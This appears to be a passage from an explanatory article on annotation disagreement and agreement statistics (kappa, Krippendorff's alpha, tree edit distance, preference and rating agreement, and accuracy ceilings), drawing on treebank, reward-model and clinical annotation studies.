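| The right tag depended on difficult linguistic judgements | 19.5% |
| The right tag was unclear even in context | 12.0% |
| The gold standard was inconsistent, or had no rule for the case | 28.0% |
| The gold standard was wrong | 15.5% |

The last three rows add up to 55.5%, so the labels were at least partly at fault in more than half the cases. That percentage does not apply to the whole treebank, because the sample contains only words that the tagger supposedly got wrong. Since the tagger was 97.3% accurate, the largest class, at 28% of the sample, corresponds to less than one word in a hundred.

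Manning concluded that better machine learning could add little. Even if it corrected every error in the first three rows, which make up a quarter of the total, accuracy would rise only from 97.3% to about 98%. Inconsistent labels were a larger obstacle, because a tagger cannot learn a distinction that the annotators did not make consistently. Manning therefore looked for improvement in descriptive linguistics, which here means working out better categories for English words, with clearer boundaries, and relabelling the corpus to fit them.

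He also thought this remedy was limited, because some words may not belong properly to any one of a small number of categories. A project can tag such words consistently by adopting a convention, but the convention will have no strong linguistic basis. SUSANNE's rule that "worth" is a preposition looks like one of these conventions. Annotators who learn the rule will agree on the tag, but their agreement is evidence that they know the rule and only weak evidence that "worth" is a preposition.

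### Are the experts really making mistakes?

Babarczy and colleagues treated most disagreements as failures by one annotator. Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014), in *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?*, argued instead that most part-of-speech disagreements are between defensible analyses, and that projects should keep them rather than write ever more specific guidelines to suppress them. In their examples, "his" in "Noam likes his car" can be a determiner or a pronoun, and "social" in "social media" can be an adjective or part of a noun.

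Plank and colleagues asked annotators with degrees in linguistics to tag newspaper text, transcribed speech and Twitter posts, using only 12 broad tags. Two annotators tagged each of 500 sentences or posts from each source. They deliberately gave the annotators no guidelines for the hard cases, then counted how often the annotators confused each pair of tags.

Experts confused many of the same pairs of labels in speech, newspapers and Twitter posts. When the pairs were ranked by how often they were confused, the rank correlation was 0.64 between speech and newspapers and 0.87 between speech and Twitter. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and one near 0 means the orders are unrelated. Lay people recruited online also confused many of these pairs, with a correlation of 0.49 with the experts on newspaper text. The pattern was weaker among annotators of French social media, whose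 confusions had a correlation of 0.29 with those on English Twitter. Careless mistakes would be scattered more evenly, so Plank and colleagues took the pattern as a sign of underlying ambiguity.

However, annotators can also make the same mistake repeatedly. Blaheta found that Penn annotators repeatedly confused past tenses with participles in cases where the correct tag was clear. Plank and colleagues therefore tested separately whether conflicting tags could be justified. They collected 440 pairs of conflicting tags from the newspaper text and asked three people with doctorates in linguistics whether each tag was plausible in its context. Only about 20% of the conflicts involved an error. They estimated that fewer than 2% of all the tags lacked any linguistic justification.

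Nine members of linguistics faculties also gave their preferred analyses of ten of the hard examples. They disagreed among themselves on eight of the ten. The sample is small, and the count doesn't show whether the linguists split evenly or only one dissented, but the result suggests that more expertise would not have produced one answer.

These results conflict less with the SUSANNE study than they first appear to. Babarczy and Sampson had rules for thousands of difficult cases, so they could make mistakes in applying them. The annotators in the 2014 study had no such rules, so neither "determiner" nor "pronoun" was an error for "his" in "his car". Asking whether a tag is plausible is also a weaker test than asking whether it is the best one under a particular scheme. If a project had a rule that "his" is always a determiner, that disagreement would largely disappear, and an annotator who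 still chose "pronoun" would be making a slip.

Plank and colleagues object that a system trained on labels made under the rule would be biased towards one linguistic theory. The rule seems to do little harm for "his car", where everyone understands the phrase in the same way and only the name of the category is in dispute. A rule would do more harm if annotators understood a sentence differently but all had to record the same reading.

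### Variation and error in 2026

Linguists were still debating this in early 2026, mostly for labels that describe meaning. On Lingtyp, a mailing list for researchers who compare languages, Björn Wiemer asked what to do when trained annotators keep disagreeing. He cited Weber-Genzel and colleagues' 2024 distinction between human label variation, where annotators choose different labels for valid reasons, and annotation error, where there is no valid reason for a label.

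Wiemer's example was the Polish sentence "Niech Pan siądzie!", roughly "May you sit down!" It can express a command, permission or indifference. Martin Haspelmath replied that annotation categories need clear and simple definitions. Wiemer agreed, and suggested replacing labels like "permission" with simpler questions, such as whether the speaker is responding to a request. But he pointed out that annotators would then have more questions to answer and need more training, and that even a rich context might not determine a single label.

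In *complex annotations and inter-rater reliability*, Bohnemeyer (2026) sorted Wiemer's problems into at least three groups: interpreting a sentence, choosing terms to report the analysis, and open questions of theory. He did not think any of them was particularly tied to annotation. For instance, linguists have no complete classification of the things people do by speaking, such as ordering and permitting, and he had begun to think they may never have one. Someone writing guidelines still has to choose a list, and that choice will cause some disagreements.

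In the same thread, Croft (2026) questioned whether anyone can reliably tell variation from error. An annotator is like someone overhearing a conversation with less context than the speakers, and even the speakers misunderstand one another. Annotators must also use labels with sharp boundaries for meanings that shade into each other. Croft concluded that disagreement about meaning is inevitable and that reviewers of research should accept it.

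The distinction is hard to apply to a label alone, because the label does not show why the annotator chose it. Two people may tag the Polish sentence as a command, one after reading the whole scene and the other without noticing that the visitor had asked for a chair. An annotator's explanation would help separate these cases. Croft's argument is also about meaning, and it is weaker for a scheme like SUSANNE, where annotators could settle most disputes once someone found the right page or fact.

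Published figures may overstate how well annotators agree on meaning. In an earlier discussion on the list, in 2023, Volker Gast described a project on words for "immediately" in five European languages. Its annotators agreed surprisingly little, even on categories the team had thought straightforward, such as whether a verb involves an agent. He knew of at least two other projects whose teams had tested agreement, found it very poor and carried on without testing it again.

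### Four causes and what removes them

Most of the disagreements above have one of four causes, distinguished by what it would take for the two annotators to agree on a label.

| Cause | What would settle it | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Pointing to the rule or the word | "to" in "to Norman" | A second, independent check |
| Missing information | Finding a fact | The origin of "Medau" | Reference works, more context |
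| Missing convention | Choosing a rule | "his" as determiner or pronoun | Clearer guidelines |
| Real ambiguity | Nothing in the text, rules or known facts | "They discussed the plan to sell the house on Monday" | None, though a rule can hide it |

Most of the SUSANNE disagreements came from slips, missing information or missing conventions. There were 68 slips, made up of 53 misjudgements and 15 accidentally skipped words. Missing information caused 59 disagreements, and missing conventions caused 50, if these include the participles and dictionary gaps. Four of the remaining six involved misprints, which the annotators did not always correct in the same way.

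More training mainly reduces slips, and only those caused by not knowing the rules. Even Babarczy and Sampson made dozens of slips. Comparing two independent annotations catches many slips that training does not prevent, as the Turku team found with its Finnish trees. Longer guidelines can cause more slips, because annotators can overlook each added rule, such as the one for "1992–93".

Clearer rules reduce disagreement most where conventions are missing. If SUSANNE's rules had covered all 50 of those cases and both annotators had followed them, agreement would have risen from 97.4% to about 98.1%. The gain would be larger for a scheme with more gaps, and Manning's 28% figure suggests that the Penn tags are such a scheme.

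Annotators can't learn who Medau was from training or a clearer rule. A team can give them a better dictionary or the rest of the document, or it can use one tag for all proper names so that they don't need to know. But with a single tag, the corpus would no longer distinguish people from organisations.

A real ambiguity has two possible readings even in full context. In the example in the table, either the discussion or the sale might be on Monday. A team could tell its annotators to attach such phrases to the nearest verb. They would then agree that the sale was on Monday without knowing whether it was. To preserve the uncertainty, the team would have to record both analyses.

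## Which agreement statistic fits trees, and which fits preferences and ratings?

Agreement figures from different annotation tasks are hard to compare. Babarczy and Sampson agreed on 97.4% of part-of-speech tags, with 333 tags to choose from. Two Prague annotators agreed on 75.1% of plural nouns, but they were answering a yes-or-no question, so they would match by luck far more often. Chance-corrected statistics are meant to put such tasks on one scale.

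### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen published the best-known of these statistics in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa's numerator is the agreement that annotators reached beyond chance, and its denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when they agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

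In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances from a dialogue into statements and requests for information.

| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Annotators A and B agree on 20 + 50 = 70 of the 100 utterances, so observed agreement is 0.70. A chose "statement" 30% of the time and B chose it 40% of the time. If they had labelled independently and at random in these proportions, we would expect both to choose "statement" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the utterances and "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Expected agreement is therefore 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.35, which means the annotators reached about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

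Other statistics use the same formula but pool the annotators' labels before calculating chance agreement. Pooling makes almost no difference in this example (0.34), but the gap widens when annotators favour different labels. *The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004) gives an example in which two annotators agree on 65% of items, but one uses a label for 75% of them and the other for 40%. Cohen's kappa is 0.42 and the pooled version is 0.27. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling when a team wants to know whether other annotators would produce the same labels. This is usually the question, because most projects have only one annotator for most items.

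### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa counts every mismatch as equally bad. Klaus Krippendorff's alpha can count some as worse than others, because it starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha requires a distance function, which assigns a distance to any two labels, with 0 for identical labels. Alpha compares observed disagreement with expected disagreement. Observed disagreement is the average distance between labels that annotators gave to the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two labels in the dataset, whichever items they belong to.

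The simplest distance function gives every mismatch a distance of 1, so observed disagreement in the dialogue example is 0.30. The annotators used "statement" 70 times and "request" 130 times, and two labels drawn at random from these 200 would differ 45.7% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.457, or 0.34, almost the same as kappa.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) shows that alpha also works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. For trees, however, alpha's main advantage is that a team can choose the distance function.

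### Why kappa does not work for trees

Kappa needs a fixed set of categories that mean the same thing for every item. Relation labels such as *obj* meet this requirement, but a kappa for relations ignores which head each word attaches to. Head positions are harder to treat as categories because their meaning changes from sentence to sentence. In "Scientists count whales from space", Annotator A attaches "space" to word 2 ("count") and Annotator B attaches it to word 3 ("whales"). A category for "words whose head is word 2" would group unrelated words from every sentence in the corpus. Skjærholt (2014), in *A chance-corrected measure of inter-annotator agreement for syntax*, rejects this approach because such a category has no linguistic meaning.

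Treating each complete tree as a category instead would make expected agreement hard to calculate, because the number of possible trees grows exponentially or faster with sentence length. Even without relation labels, five words can form 625 trees and ten words can form a billion. The team would also have to decide how likely a random annotator is to draw each tree. A parser could supply these probabilities, but it assigns higher probabilities to sensible trees, so using it would overestimate chance agreement and make the annotators look worse. Different teams would probably choose different models, so their results would not be comparable.

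Skjærholt avoided the problem by using alpha, which needs only a distance between two trees. The calculation has five steps:

1. Remove the words and keep the tree of relation labels.
2. Count the fewest edits that turn one tree into another, where an edit deletes a node, inserts one or changes a label. This count is the tree edit distance.
3. Average the squared distances between trees that annotators drew for the same sentence, to get observed disagreement.
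4. Average the squared distances between all the trees in the dataset, including those for different sentences, to get expected disagreement.
5. Divide the first average by the second and subtract the result from 1.

Turning A's tree for the whale sentence into B's takes three edits: delete *obj*, change *obl* to *nmod*, and insert *obj* above it. Annotator C drew the same tree as A but labelled "space" as *advmod*, so C's tree is one edit away from A's. B's and C's trees both have a labelled attachment score of 80% against A's, but their squared distances from it are 9 and 1.

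Skjærholt found the same tendency in a simulation that randomly changed heads and labels in 100 sentences from a Norwegian treebank. Wrong heads lowered alpha more than wrong labels did. He considered this an advantage because structure is the larger part of the work.

Skjærholt also tried two adjusted distances. One subtracted the difference in size between the trees, and alpha fell to 0.16 when each head and each label had only a 10% chance of changing. The other divided the distance by the combined size of the trees, and alpha was still 0.15 when every head and label was random. Random annotation should produce an alpha of 0, and the plain edit distance came close with −0.07. He recommended the plain distance.

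### Attachment scores and alpha compared

Skjærholt then calculated both measures for eight sets of dependency trees that several people had annotated. The table shows alpha multiplied by 100, with each set's rank in brackets.

| Data | Labelled attachment | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian, set 3 | 95.3 (1st) | 97.9 (3rd) |
| Norwegian, set 2 | 94.4 (2nd) | 98.9 (1st) |
| Norwegian, set 1 | 94.0 (3rd) | 98.4 (2nd) |
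| Copenhagen, Danish | 90.4 (4th) | 95.7 (5th) |
| Copenhagen, English | 88.4 (5th) | 92.4 (6th) |
| Copenhagen, Italian | 81.3 (6th) | 84.5 (8th) |
| Copenhagen, Spanish | 78.9 (7th) | 86.6 (7th) |
| Prague Czech-English | 68.0 (8th) | 95.9 (4th) |

The three Norwegian sets have only 110 to 150 sentences each and differ by about a point on either measure, so their order may not mean much. The difference in ranking is clearer for the Prague data, which has the lowest attachment score of the eight sets but one of the higher alphas.

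The Prague annotators worked on a layer of the treebank that represents meaning. It leaves out words with little meaning of their own and adds nodes for things the sentence implies but does not mention. The annotators therefore had to insert and delete nodes, but an attachment score assumes that both annotators have the same words in the same order. To calculate it, Skjærholt had to leave out 1,178 of the 3,531 sentences because the annotators' trees had different numbers of nodes. Even where two trees had the same number, the nodes might not correspond. If one annotator added a node near the start and the other added one near the end, every node in between would be compared with the wrong partner. With tree edit distance, an extra node counts as one edit and the rest of the tree can still be matched correctly.

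The attachment score of 68.0 therefore understates how well the Prague annotators agreed. The alpha of 95.9 measures how far their disagreement fell below the expected level, not the percentage of decisions on which they agreed. That expected level comes largely from comparing unrelated sentences, whose trees differ greatly in size and shape, so even a fair amount of disagreement about one sentence is small by comparison.

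The labelled attachment score seems the better choice for dependency trees when annotators share a fixed list of words, and alpha with tree edit distance is better when they can add or remove nodes. Skjærholt rejects attachment scores because they are not corrected for chance, although he acknowledges that his experiments revealed no serious shortcomings in them. Ordinary dependency trees have little chance agreement to correct, since the labelled attachment score was 0.9% when he made every head and label random. The score is also easy to interpret, and researchers can compare it directly with a parser's.

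### Two-way preferences

Chance agreement matters far more for preferences, because there may be only two labels. Suppose a project randomises which response appears first and each annotator chooses the first response half the time. Expected agreement is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the formula simplifies:

kappa = (agreement − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2 × agreement − 1

Annotators who agree on 73% of pairs therefore have a kappa of 0.46. Here kappa is the percentage agreement on a different scale.

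Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, interpret kappa using a model in which annotators always agree on easy items and toss a coin on hard ones. If the labels are balanced, kappa then estimates the share of easy items. At a kappa of 0.46, annotators would agree on the 46% of pairs that are easy and, by luck, on half of the other 54%, which adds up to 73%. Real pairs are not simply easy or hard, as Beigman Klebanov and Beigman recognise, but the model shows that 27 points of that 73% could be luck.

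The simple formula fails if annotators favour one position. If both choose the first response 70% of the time, perhaps because they read it more carefully, expected agreement rises to 0.58. The same 73% agreement then gives a kappa of only 0.36.

Kappa also depends on what the labels refer to. Suppose every pair contains one response from system X and one from system Y, and both annotators prefer X's response 80% of the time. If the labels are "first" and "second", in random order, 73% agreement is still a kappa of 0.46. If the labels are "X" and "Y", expected agreement rises to 0.68 and kappa drops to 0.16 for the same judgements. The higher kappa measures how well annotators agree about which response is better, while the lower one measures how well they agree about when Y beats X, beyond their shared view that X is usually better. A published kappa for preferences is therefore hard to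 interpret without knowing which labels the researchers used.

### Ties and "slightly better"

A tie option gives annotators a third label. If they used all three equally often, the agreement expected by chance would fall to one third, and 73% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. But raw agreement would probably fall too, because one annotator may call a close pair a tie while the other prefers one response.

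If one annotator marks a tie and the other prefers a response, ordinary kappa counts this as total disagreement, the same as if they had chosen opposite responses. With alpha, a tie can be half as far from each response as the responses are from each other. Artstein and Poesio give a similar example with three categories of utterance, one of which lies between the other two. Their annotators agree on 88 of 100 items and choose opposite categories for six. On the remaining six, only one annotator chooses the middle category. Counting each of those last six as half a disagreement reduces observed disagreement from 0.12 to 0.09. It also reduces expected disagreement, so alpha rises only from 0.80 to 0.82.

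According to the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, kappa tends to increase when researchers merge neighbouring categories on an ordered scale, because most mistakes fall just to one side of the right category. A project that merges "slightly better" and "much better" will therefore usually report a higher kappa than one that keeps them separate, even from the same labels.

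Alpha can account for degrees of preference, but the distance function has to suit the purpose. The next table compares three functions for the HelpSteer2-Preference scale, where negative labels favour Response 1 and positive labels favour Response 2.

| Two annotators' labels | Any mismatch | Squared difference | Direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and −1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 and 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
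| −3 and 3 | 1 | 36 | 1 |

The squared difference, which seems natural for a numbered scale, treats −3 and −1, which favour the same response, as being as far apart as −1 and 1, which favour different ones. A developer who trains a reward model only on which response won should measure agreement on direction. One who also trains on the strength of the preference could use a distance function that gives some weight to differences in strength and more to differences in direction. *krippendorffsalpha*, a package for the statistics language R, lets users write their own distance functions.

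### Lopsided labels

Chance agreement also rises when annotators use one label much more than the others. Di Eugenio and Glass compare two cases in which annotators agree on 90 of 100 items. In the first, each annotator uses both labels equally often, and kappa is 0.80. In the second, both use the same label 95 times and the other five times, and they never agree on the rare one. Kappa is then −0.048, slightly worse than chance.

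*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in data for reward models. The annotators were four language models, which labelled answers to questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They labelled each answer separately, and the researchers then turned the labelled answers into preference pairs. For the 1,139 responses that attempted an answer, the models judged, among other things, whether the answer was correct and how far the supplied legal passages supported it.

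| Judgement | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the passages | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 |
| Correct | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 |

The kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, a pooled version for more than two annotators. Chance agreement on support is high because 86% of the labels were "fully supported". That left 25.3 percentage points of possible agreement above chance, and the judges reached 9.6 of them, so kappa was 9.6/25.3, or 0.379. Raw agreement on correctness was only about ten points higher than on support, but its kappa was twice as large.

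The low kappa reflects a real weakness, because the judges mostly agreed that answers were fine but agreed much less about which ones had problems. These figures imply that when at least one of two judges chose a label other than "fully supported", the two gave the same label at most about 28% of the time. Artstein and Poesio defend chance correction because, when one label is very common, reliability should be judged by whether annotators agree on the rare ones.

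Still, the disagreement had little effect on the finished dataset. When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the preference pairs from the other judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same preferred response and only 1.2% reversed. Most pairs depended on whether a response had attempted an answer, and the judges agreed on that 99.9% of the time.

### Ratings

Ratings have an order, so a 3 and a 4 should count as closer than a 0 and a 4. Krippendorff shows how this affects alpha with a small dataset in which four people rate 12 items from 1 to 5, with some ratings missing. Alpha is 0.743 if every mismatch counts the same, 0.815 with an ordinal distance and 0.849 with an interval distance. The last two values are higher because most disagreements are between neighbouring ratings.

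The interval distance is the squared difference between two ratings, which assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. The ordinal distance uses only the order of the ratings and how often people chose each one. In Krippendorff's data, nine 1s, thirteen 2s and ten 3s can be compared with another rating. To find the ordinal distance between 1 and 3, we add half of the 1s, all of the 2s and half of the 3s (4.5 + 13 + 5 = 22.5), then square the sum. Two ratings are therefore far apart if many others lie between them. Ordinal alpha suits scales whose steps may be unequal. But evaluators who compare systems by their average ratings already treat the steps as equal, so interval alpha matches how they use the data.

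Researchers also use the intraclass correlation for ratings. It estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the responses, rather than from differences between raters or from random error. Artstein and Poesio derive alpha from the same comparison of variances, and Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, describe kappa as directly analogous to the intraclass correlation.

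The intraclass correlation has several versions, which give different results when raters use the scale differently. Suppose one person rates three responses 1, 2 and 3, and a colleague rates them 2, 3 and 4. They rank the responses identically but never give the same rating, so raw agreement is zero. The version that measures consistency ignores the constant gap and gives 1.0. The version that measures absolute agreement gives 0.67, and interval alpha gives 0.55.

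Consistency is enough if the same people rate every system, because a generous rater then raises all the averages equally and doesn't affect the comparison. If different people rate different systems, the team needs absolute agreement, because a system could win just by having generous raters.

Landis and Koch's data shows how large such a difference can be. Two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, reviewed the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and classified each as having certain, probable, possible or doubtful multiple sclerosis. They agreed on only 43% of the patients. The Winnipeg neurologist called 56% of the cases certain, while the New Orleans neurologist called 30% certain. In 70 of their 85 disagreements, the Winnipeg neurologist gave the more confident diagnosis. Much of the disagreement arose because they used different thresholds between categories, which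 a single low agreement figure would not reveal.

### What counts as good agreement?

Many researchers judge agreement by fixed thresholds. Landis and Koch labeled a kappa of 0.21–0.40 "fair", 0.41–0.60 "moderate", 0.61–0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They proposed these bands as benchmarks for discussing the multiple sclerosis data and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary".

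Computational linguists mostly adopted a stricter rule from content analysis, in which researchers code texts by hand and draw conclusions from the codes. Krippendorff had suggested in 1980 that values above 0.8 were good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allowed tentative conclusions. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 1996) brought kappa and these thresholds to the attention of computational linguists. Di Eugenio and Glass complain that the field adopted the thresholds without question, although Krippendorff had presented them only as a plausible standard. Krippendorff later called even 0.8 a "pretty low standard".

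Agreement on 73% of two-way preferences, with a kappa of 0.46, is "moderate" by one convention but well below the threshold for usable data by the other. If annotators chose each position equally often, they would have to agree on 83.5% of pairs to reach a kappa of 0.67 and on 90% to reach 0.8.

One reason not to carry either convention over to a new task is that the value depends on how categories and distances are defined. Merging the neurologists' four diagnoses into two, certain or probable against possible or doubtful, raises their kappa from 0.21 to 0.41. Artstein and Poesio report a more extreme case, in which annotators marked the passage of a dialogue that an expression referred to. Alpha was 0.998 when calculated from where the passage began in the whole dialogue, and as low as 0.122 when calculated from its position relative to the expression. The passages were usually close to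 the expression, so agreement looked almost perfect compared with picking random places in the dialogue, but barely better than picking typical distances from the expression.

The purpose of the data also matters. Krippendorff chose 0.8 because he had found that correlations between hand-coded variables tended not to be statistically significant when reliability was lower. Reidsma and Carletta argue in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that this reason is irrelevant to training data, because a system can learn from labels with many random errors but will copy systematic errors.

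The number of annotators also affects what a kappa value implies about label quality. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman imagine two annotators who agree on 900 of 1,000 items, for a kappa of 0.8. Under their model of easy and hard items, as many as 125 of those agreements could plausibly be due to chance. If five annotators all agree on 660 items, kappa may be only about 0.64, but fewer than 5% of the unanimous labels are likely to be due to chance. A project that discarded the second dataset for missing the threshold would lose the cleaner labels.

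Artstein and Poesio think 0.8 is a good threshold if a project must have one, but they doubt that one cutoff suits every purpose and would not make meeting it a condition of publication. They ask researchers to publish the full table of who chose which label, the number of annotators, and whether the annotators worked independently. In a later chapter, Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data as well as to accept or reject an annotation scheme.

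## Does disagreement between annotators cap the accuracy a system can reach?

Disagreement between annotators limits some scores, but the limit is usually higher than the agreement figure, and it depends on what researchers compare the system's answers with. Thresholds such as 0.8 are rules of thumb for deciding whether labels are good enough to use, but anyone can check with simple arithmetic whether a system can score higher than people agree with one another.

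### Three targets

Suppose 80% of trained annotators would attach "from space" to "count" in the whale sentence, and 20% would attach it to "whales". If a parser always chooses "count", its chance of being marked correct depends on what it is scored against.

| Target | Chance that "count" matches it |
|---|---|
| The label of one annotator, picked at random | 80% |
| The majority label of three annotators | about 90% |
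| The truth about what the writer meant | 100% or 0% |

No parser can average more than 80% when scored against one annotator's labels, because its output can't depend on which annotator the researchers pick. The majority label varies less from one group of annotators to the next, so the limit is higher for a parser scored against it.

Adjudication has a similar effect. The Turku annotators, for example, matched the adjudicated Finnish trees much more often than they matched each other.

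Disagreement between annotators does not limit a system's accuracy measured against the truth. Either the scientists were counting from space or they were not, and a parser can be right about this even if most annotators are wrong. But researchers rarely have the truth to compare with, so they use one of the other two targets and often call the result accuracy.

### Two possible labels

Let *p* be the share of annotators who would choose label A for an item, so that 1 − *p* would choose B. Two annotators picked at random agree if both choose A or both choose B:

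agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

A system that always gives the more common answer matches a random annotator with probability *m* = max(*p*, 1 − *p*). Two random annotators agree with probability *m* × *m* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *m*). Since 1 − *m* is never larger than *m*, replacing the last factor with *m* cannot reduce the total, which becomes *m* × *m* + (1 − *m*) × *m* = *m*. Agreement between annotators is therefore never higher than *m*.

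| Annotators' split | Two annotators agree | Best system matches one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60–40 | 52% | 60% |
| 70–30 | 58% | 70% |
| 80–20 | 68% | 80% |
| 90–10 | 82% | 90% |
| 100–0 | 100% | 100% |

The system has the advantage because it never gives the minority answer, while an annotator picked at random sometimes does. The advantage disappears only when annotators are unanimous or evenly split.

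Annotators split differently on different items, but researchers usually know only the average agreement, *a*. The ceiling on accuracy against one annotator is the average of *m*, which lies between *a* and (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2. The upper bound comes from solving the agreement formula for *m*, and the ceiling reaches it when every item has the same split. When splits vary across items, the ceiling is lower for the same average agreement, because the square root rises more slowly as agreement increases, so items with high agreement raise the ceiling less than items with low agreement reduce it.

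For an average agreement of 0.80, the range is 0.80 to 0.89. All three of the following datasets have that agreement.

| Items in the dataset | Ceiling against one annotator |
|---|---|
| 60% unanimous, 40% split evenly | 80% |
| 50% unanimous, 50% split about 72–28 | 86% |
| All split about 89–11 | 89% |

The first dataset follows Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's model of easy and hard items. The popular claim is exactly right for such a dataset, and no system's expected accuracy can exceed 80%. With any other mix, the ceiling is higher than the agreement figure.

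Two labels per item cannot show which mix a dataset has. If two annotators agree on an item, a hundred others might all agree too, or 11 of them might disagree. A team needs to collect several labels for at least some items. Without them, the 75.1% agreement on whether Czech plural nouns refer to a pair or group shows only that the ceiling for that task is between 75% and 85%.

These calculations assume that any annotator might supply the test label. If one person labels both the training and test data, a system can learn that person's habits and score higher. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite a 2008 study in which a classifier trained on one annotator's labels agreed much better with new labels from the same annotator than with another annotator's. With a single annotator, the limit depends on how consistent that person is. In their own work on metaphor, they found that annotators who returned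 to a text after four to eight weeks withdrew some of the metaphors they had marked.

### Many possible labels

Part-of-speech tagging has dozens of labels, so two annotators who are both wrong may well have chosen different tags. As in the calculation for annotators who are each 97% accurate, suppose that every word has one right tag, that each annotator gives it with probability *q*, and that their mistakes are independent. Nearly all of their agreement then comes from words that both tagged correctly:

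agreement ≈ *q*²

The MIT students' agreement of 95.65% on tags implies that each was right about 97.8% of the time, since 0.978² is 0.956. A perfect tagger would therefore match one student on 97.8% of words. The Stanford tagger's score of 97.24% is below that figure, although it is higher than the students' agreement with each other. Mistakes by either person lower the agreement between two people, while a system's score is lowered by its own mistakes and those in only one set of labels.

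For heads, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 97.0% from 94.17% agreement. The best parser that Berzak and colleagues compared with their annotators scored 94.61%, so it could still have been more than two points below that limit.

The square root of agreement is the highest the ceiling can be. For any number of labels, agreement on an item is the sum of the squared shares of annotators who choose each label. That sum includes *m*², where *m* is the share who choose the most common label, so *m* can be at most the square root of agreement. The ceiling for tags scored against one student is therefore between 95.65%, the agreement itself, and 97.8%, its square root. It would be close to the lower figure if nearly all the disagreements came from words on which annotators were evenly split.

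### Copying the annotators' mistakes

The Stanford tagger's test labels came from the Penn Treebank, whose documentation estimated that 3% of its labels were wrong. If that estimate is right for the test text, a tagger that made no mistakes would score only 97%. The Stanford tagger scored 97.24%, so it must have reproduced the wrong label on at least 0.24% of the tokens, or about one in twelve of the mislabeled ones. It could learn these errors because Penn annotators made some mistakes repeatedly, in both the training text and the test text.

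Reidsma and Carletta studied this effect in a simulation, where they knew the true labels. They generated 3,000 items, each with one of five labels and a feature that helped predict it. They changed some labels to imitate an annotator's mistakes and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They scored the network twice on the other 1,000 items, once against the annotator's labels and once against the true ones.

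When the annotators' mistakes were random, the network was more accurate than its measured score suggested. The mistakes had no pattern for it to learn, so it often gave the true label and was marked wrong because the annotator had made a mistake. It therefore tolerated very low agreement, especially when the feature was a good predictor of the label.

The result was different when the annotator overused the rarest of the five labels. The network learned to overuse it too, and when agreement was low enough, its measured score was higher than its true accuracy. With a very strong link between feature and label, this began when kappa fell to about 0.55. With a moderate or strong link, it happened at kappa values that many researchers consider tolerable, and with a weak link it could happen even above 0.8.

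Reidsma and Carletta give a realistic example from dialogue. Someone who says "Yeah" may be agreeing with a statement or only showing that they are listening, and an annotator may habitually choose one of these labels. A system trained on that annotator's work would learn the habit and be marked correct for it in testing.

Researchers can partly check whether disagreement between two annotators has a pattern by taking only the items on which they disagree and testing whether one annotator's labels are correlated with the other's. If they are, the disagreement has a pattern that a system could learn. Finding no correlation is weaker evidence that there is no pattern, particularly if the annotators labelled few of the same items.

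If a system scores above the ceiling for an annotator picked at random, it may have learned habits that run through the labels, or the ceiling calculation may have used the wrong annotators or the wrong target. A score above human agreement but not above this ceiling needs no special explanation.

### Published systems and simulations

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of the belief that agreement between annotators limits how well a system can perform. They searched the literature themselves and hired a professional search service. They found six papers that stated the belief explicitly, some by prominent researchers, but none cited a source.

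They also found six papers that reported a total of 20 systems scoring above human agreement. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, identifying heart attacks from health records, and detecting stress errors in German spoken by French speakers. Across these systems, the median human agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836.

Twenty examples of systems scoring above annotator agreement are enough to refute the claim that no system can, but they do not show how common this is, because Boguslav and Cohen searched for such cases. The other systems in their comparison had a median score of 0.587, while median agreement was 0.765. Most of the papers also used kappa for people and an F-score for systems. Boguslav and Cohen point out that these are equivalent when chance agreement is close to zero, as it often is when annotators mark phrases in a text. Chance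 agreement is much higher for a task with two labels, so a system's F-score could be higher than the annotators' kappa even if the system matches them no better than they match each other.

Boguslav and Cohen argued that the 20 results were not just noise because system scores rose with agreement, with a correlation of 0.81. This argument is weak because choosing only systems that score above agreement creates some correlation by itself. Where annotators agree closely, a system must score even higher to be included. The individual cases are more convincing. In a study of testimony from real trials, people detected deception only slightly better than chance, and their kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20. A program did better, which is possible because whether a witness lied does not depend on what annotators think.

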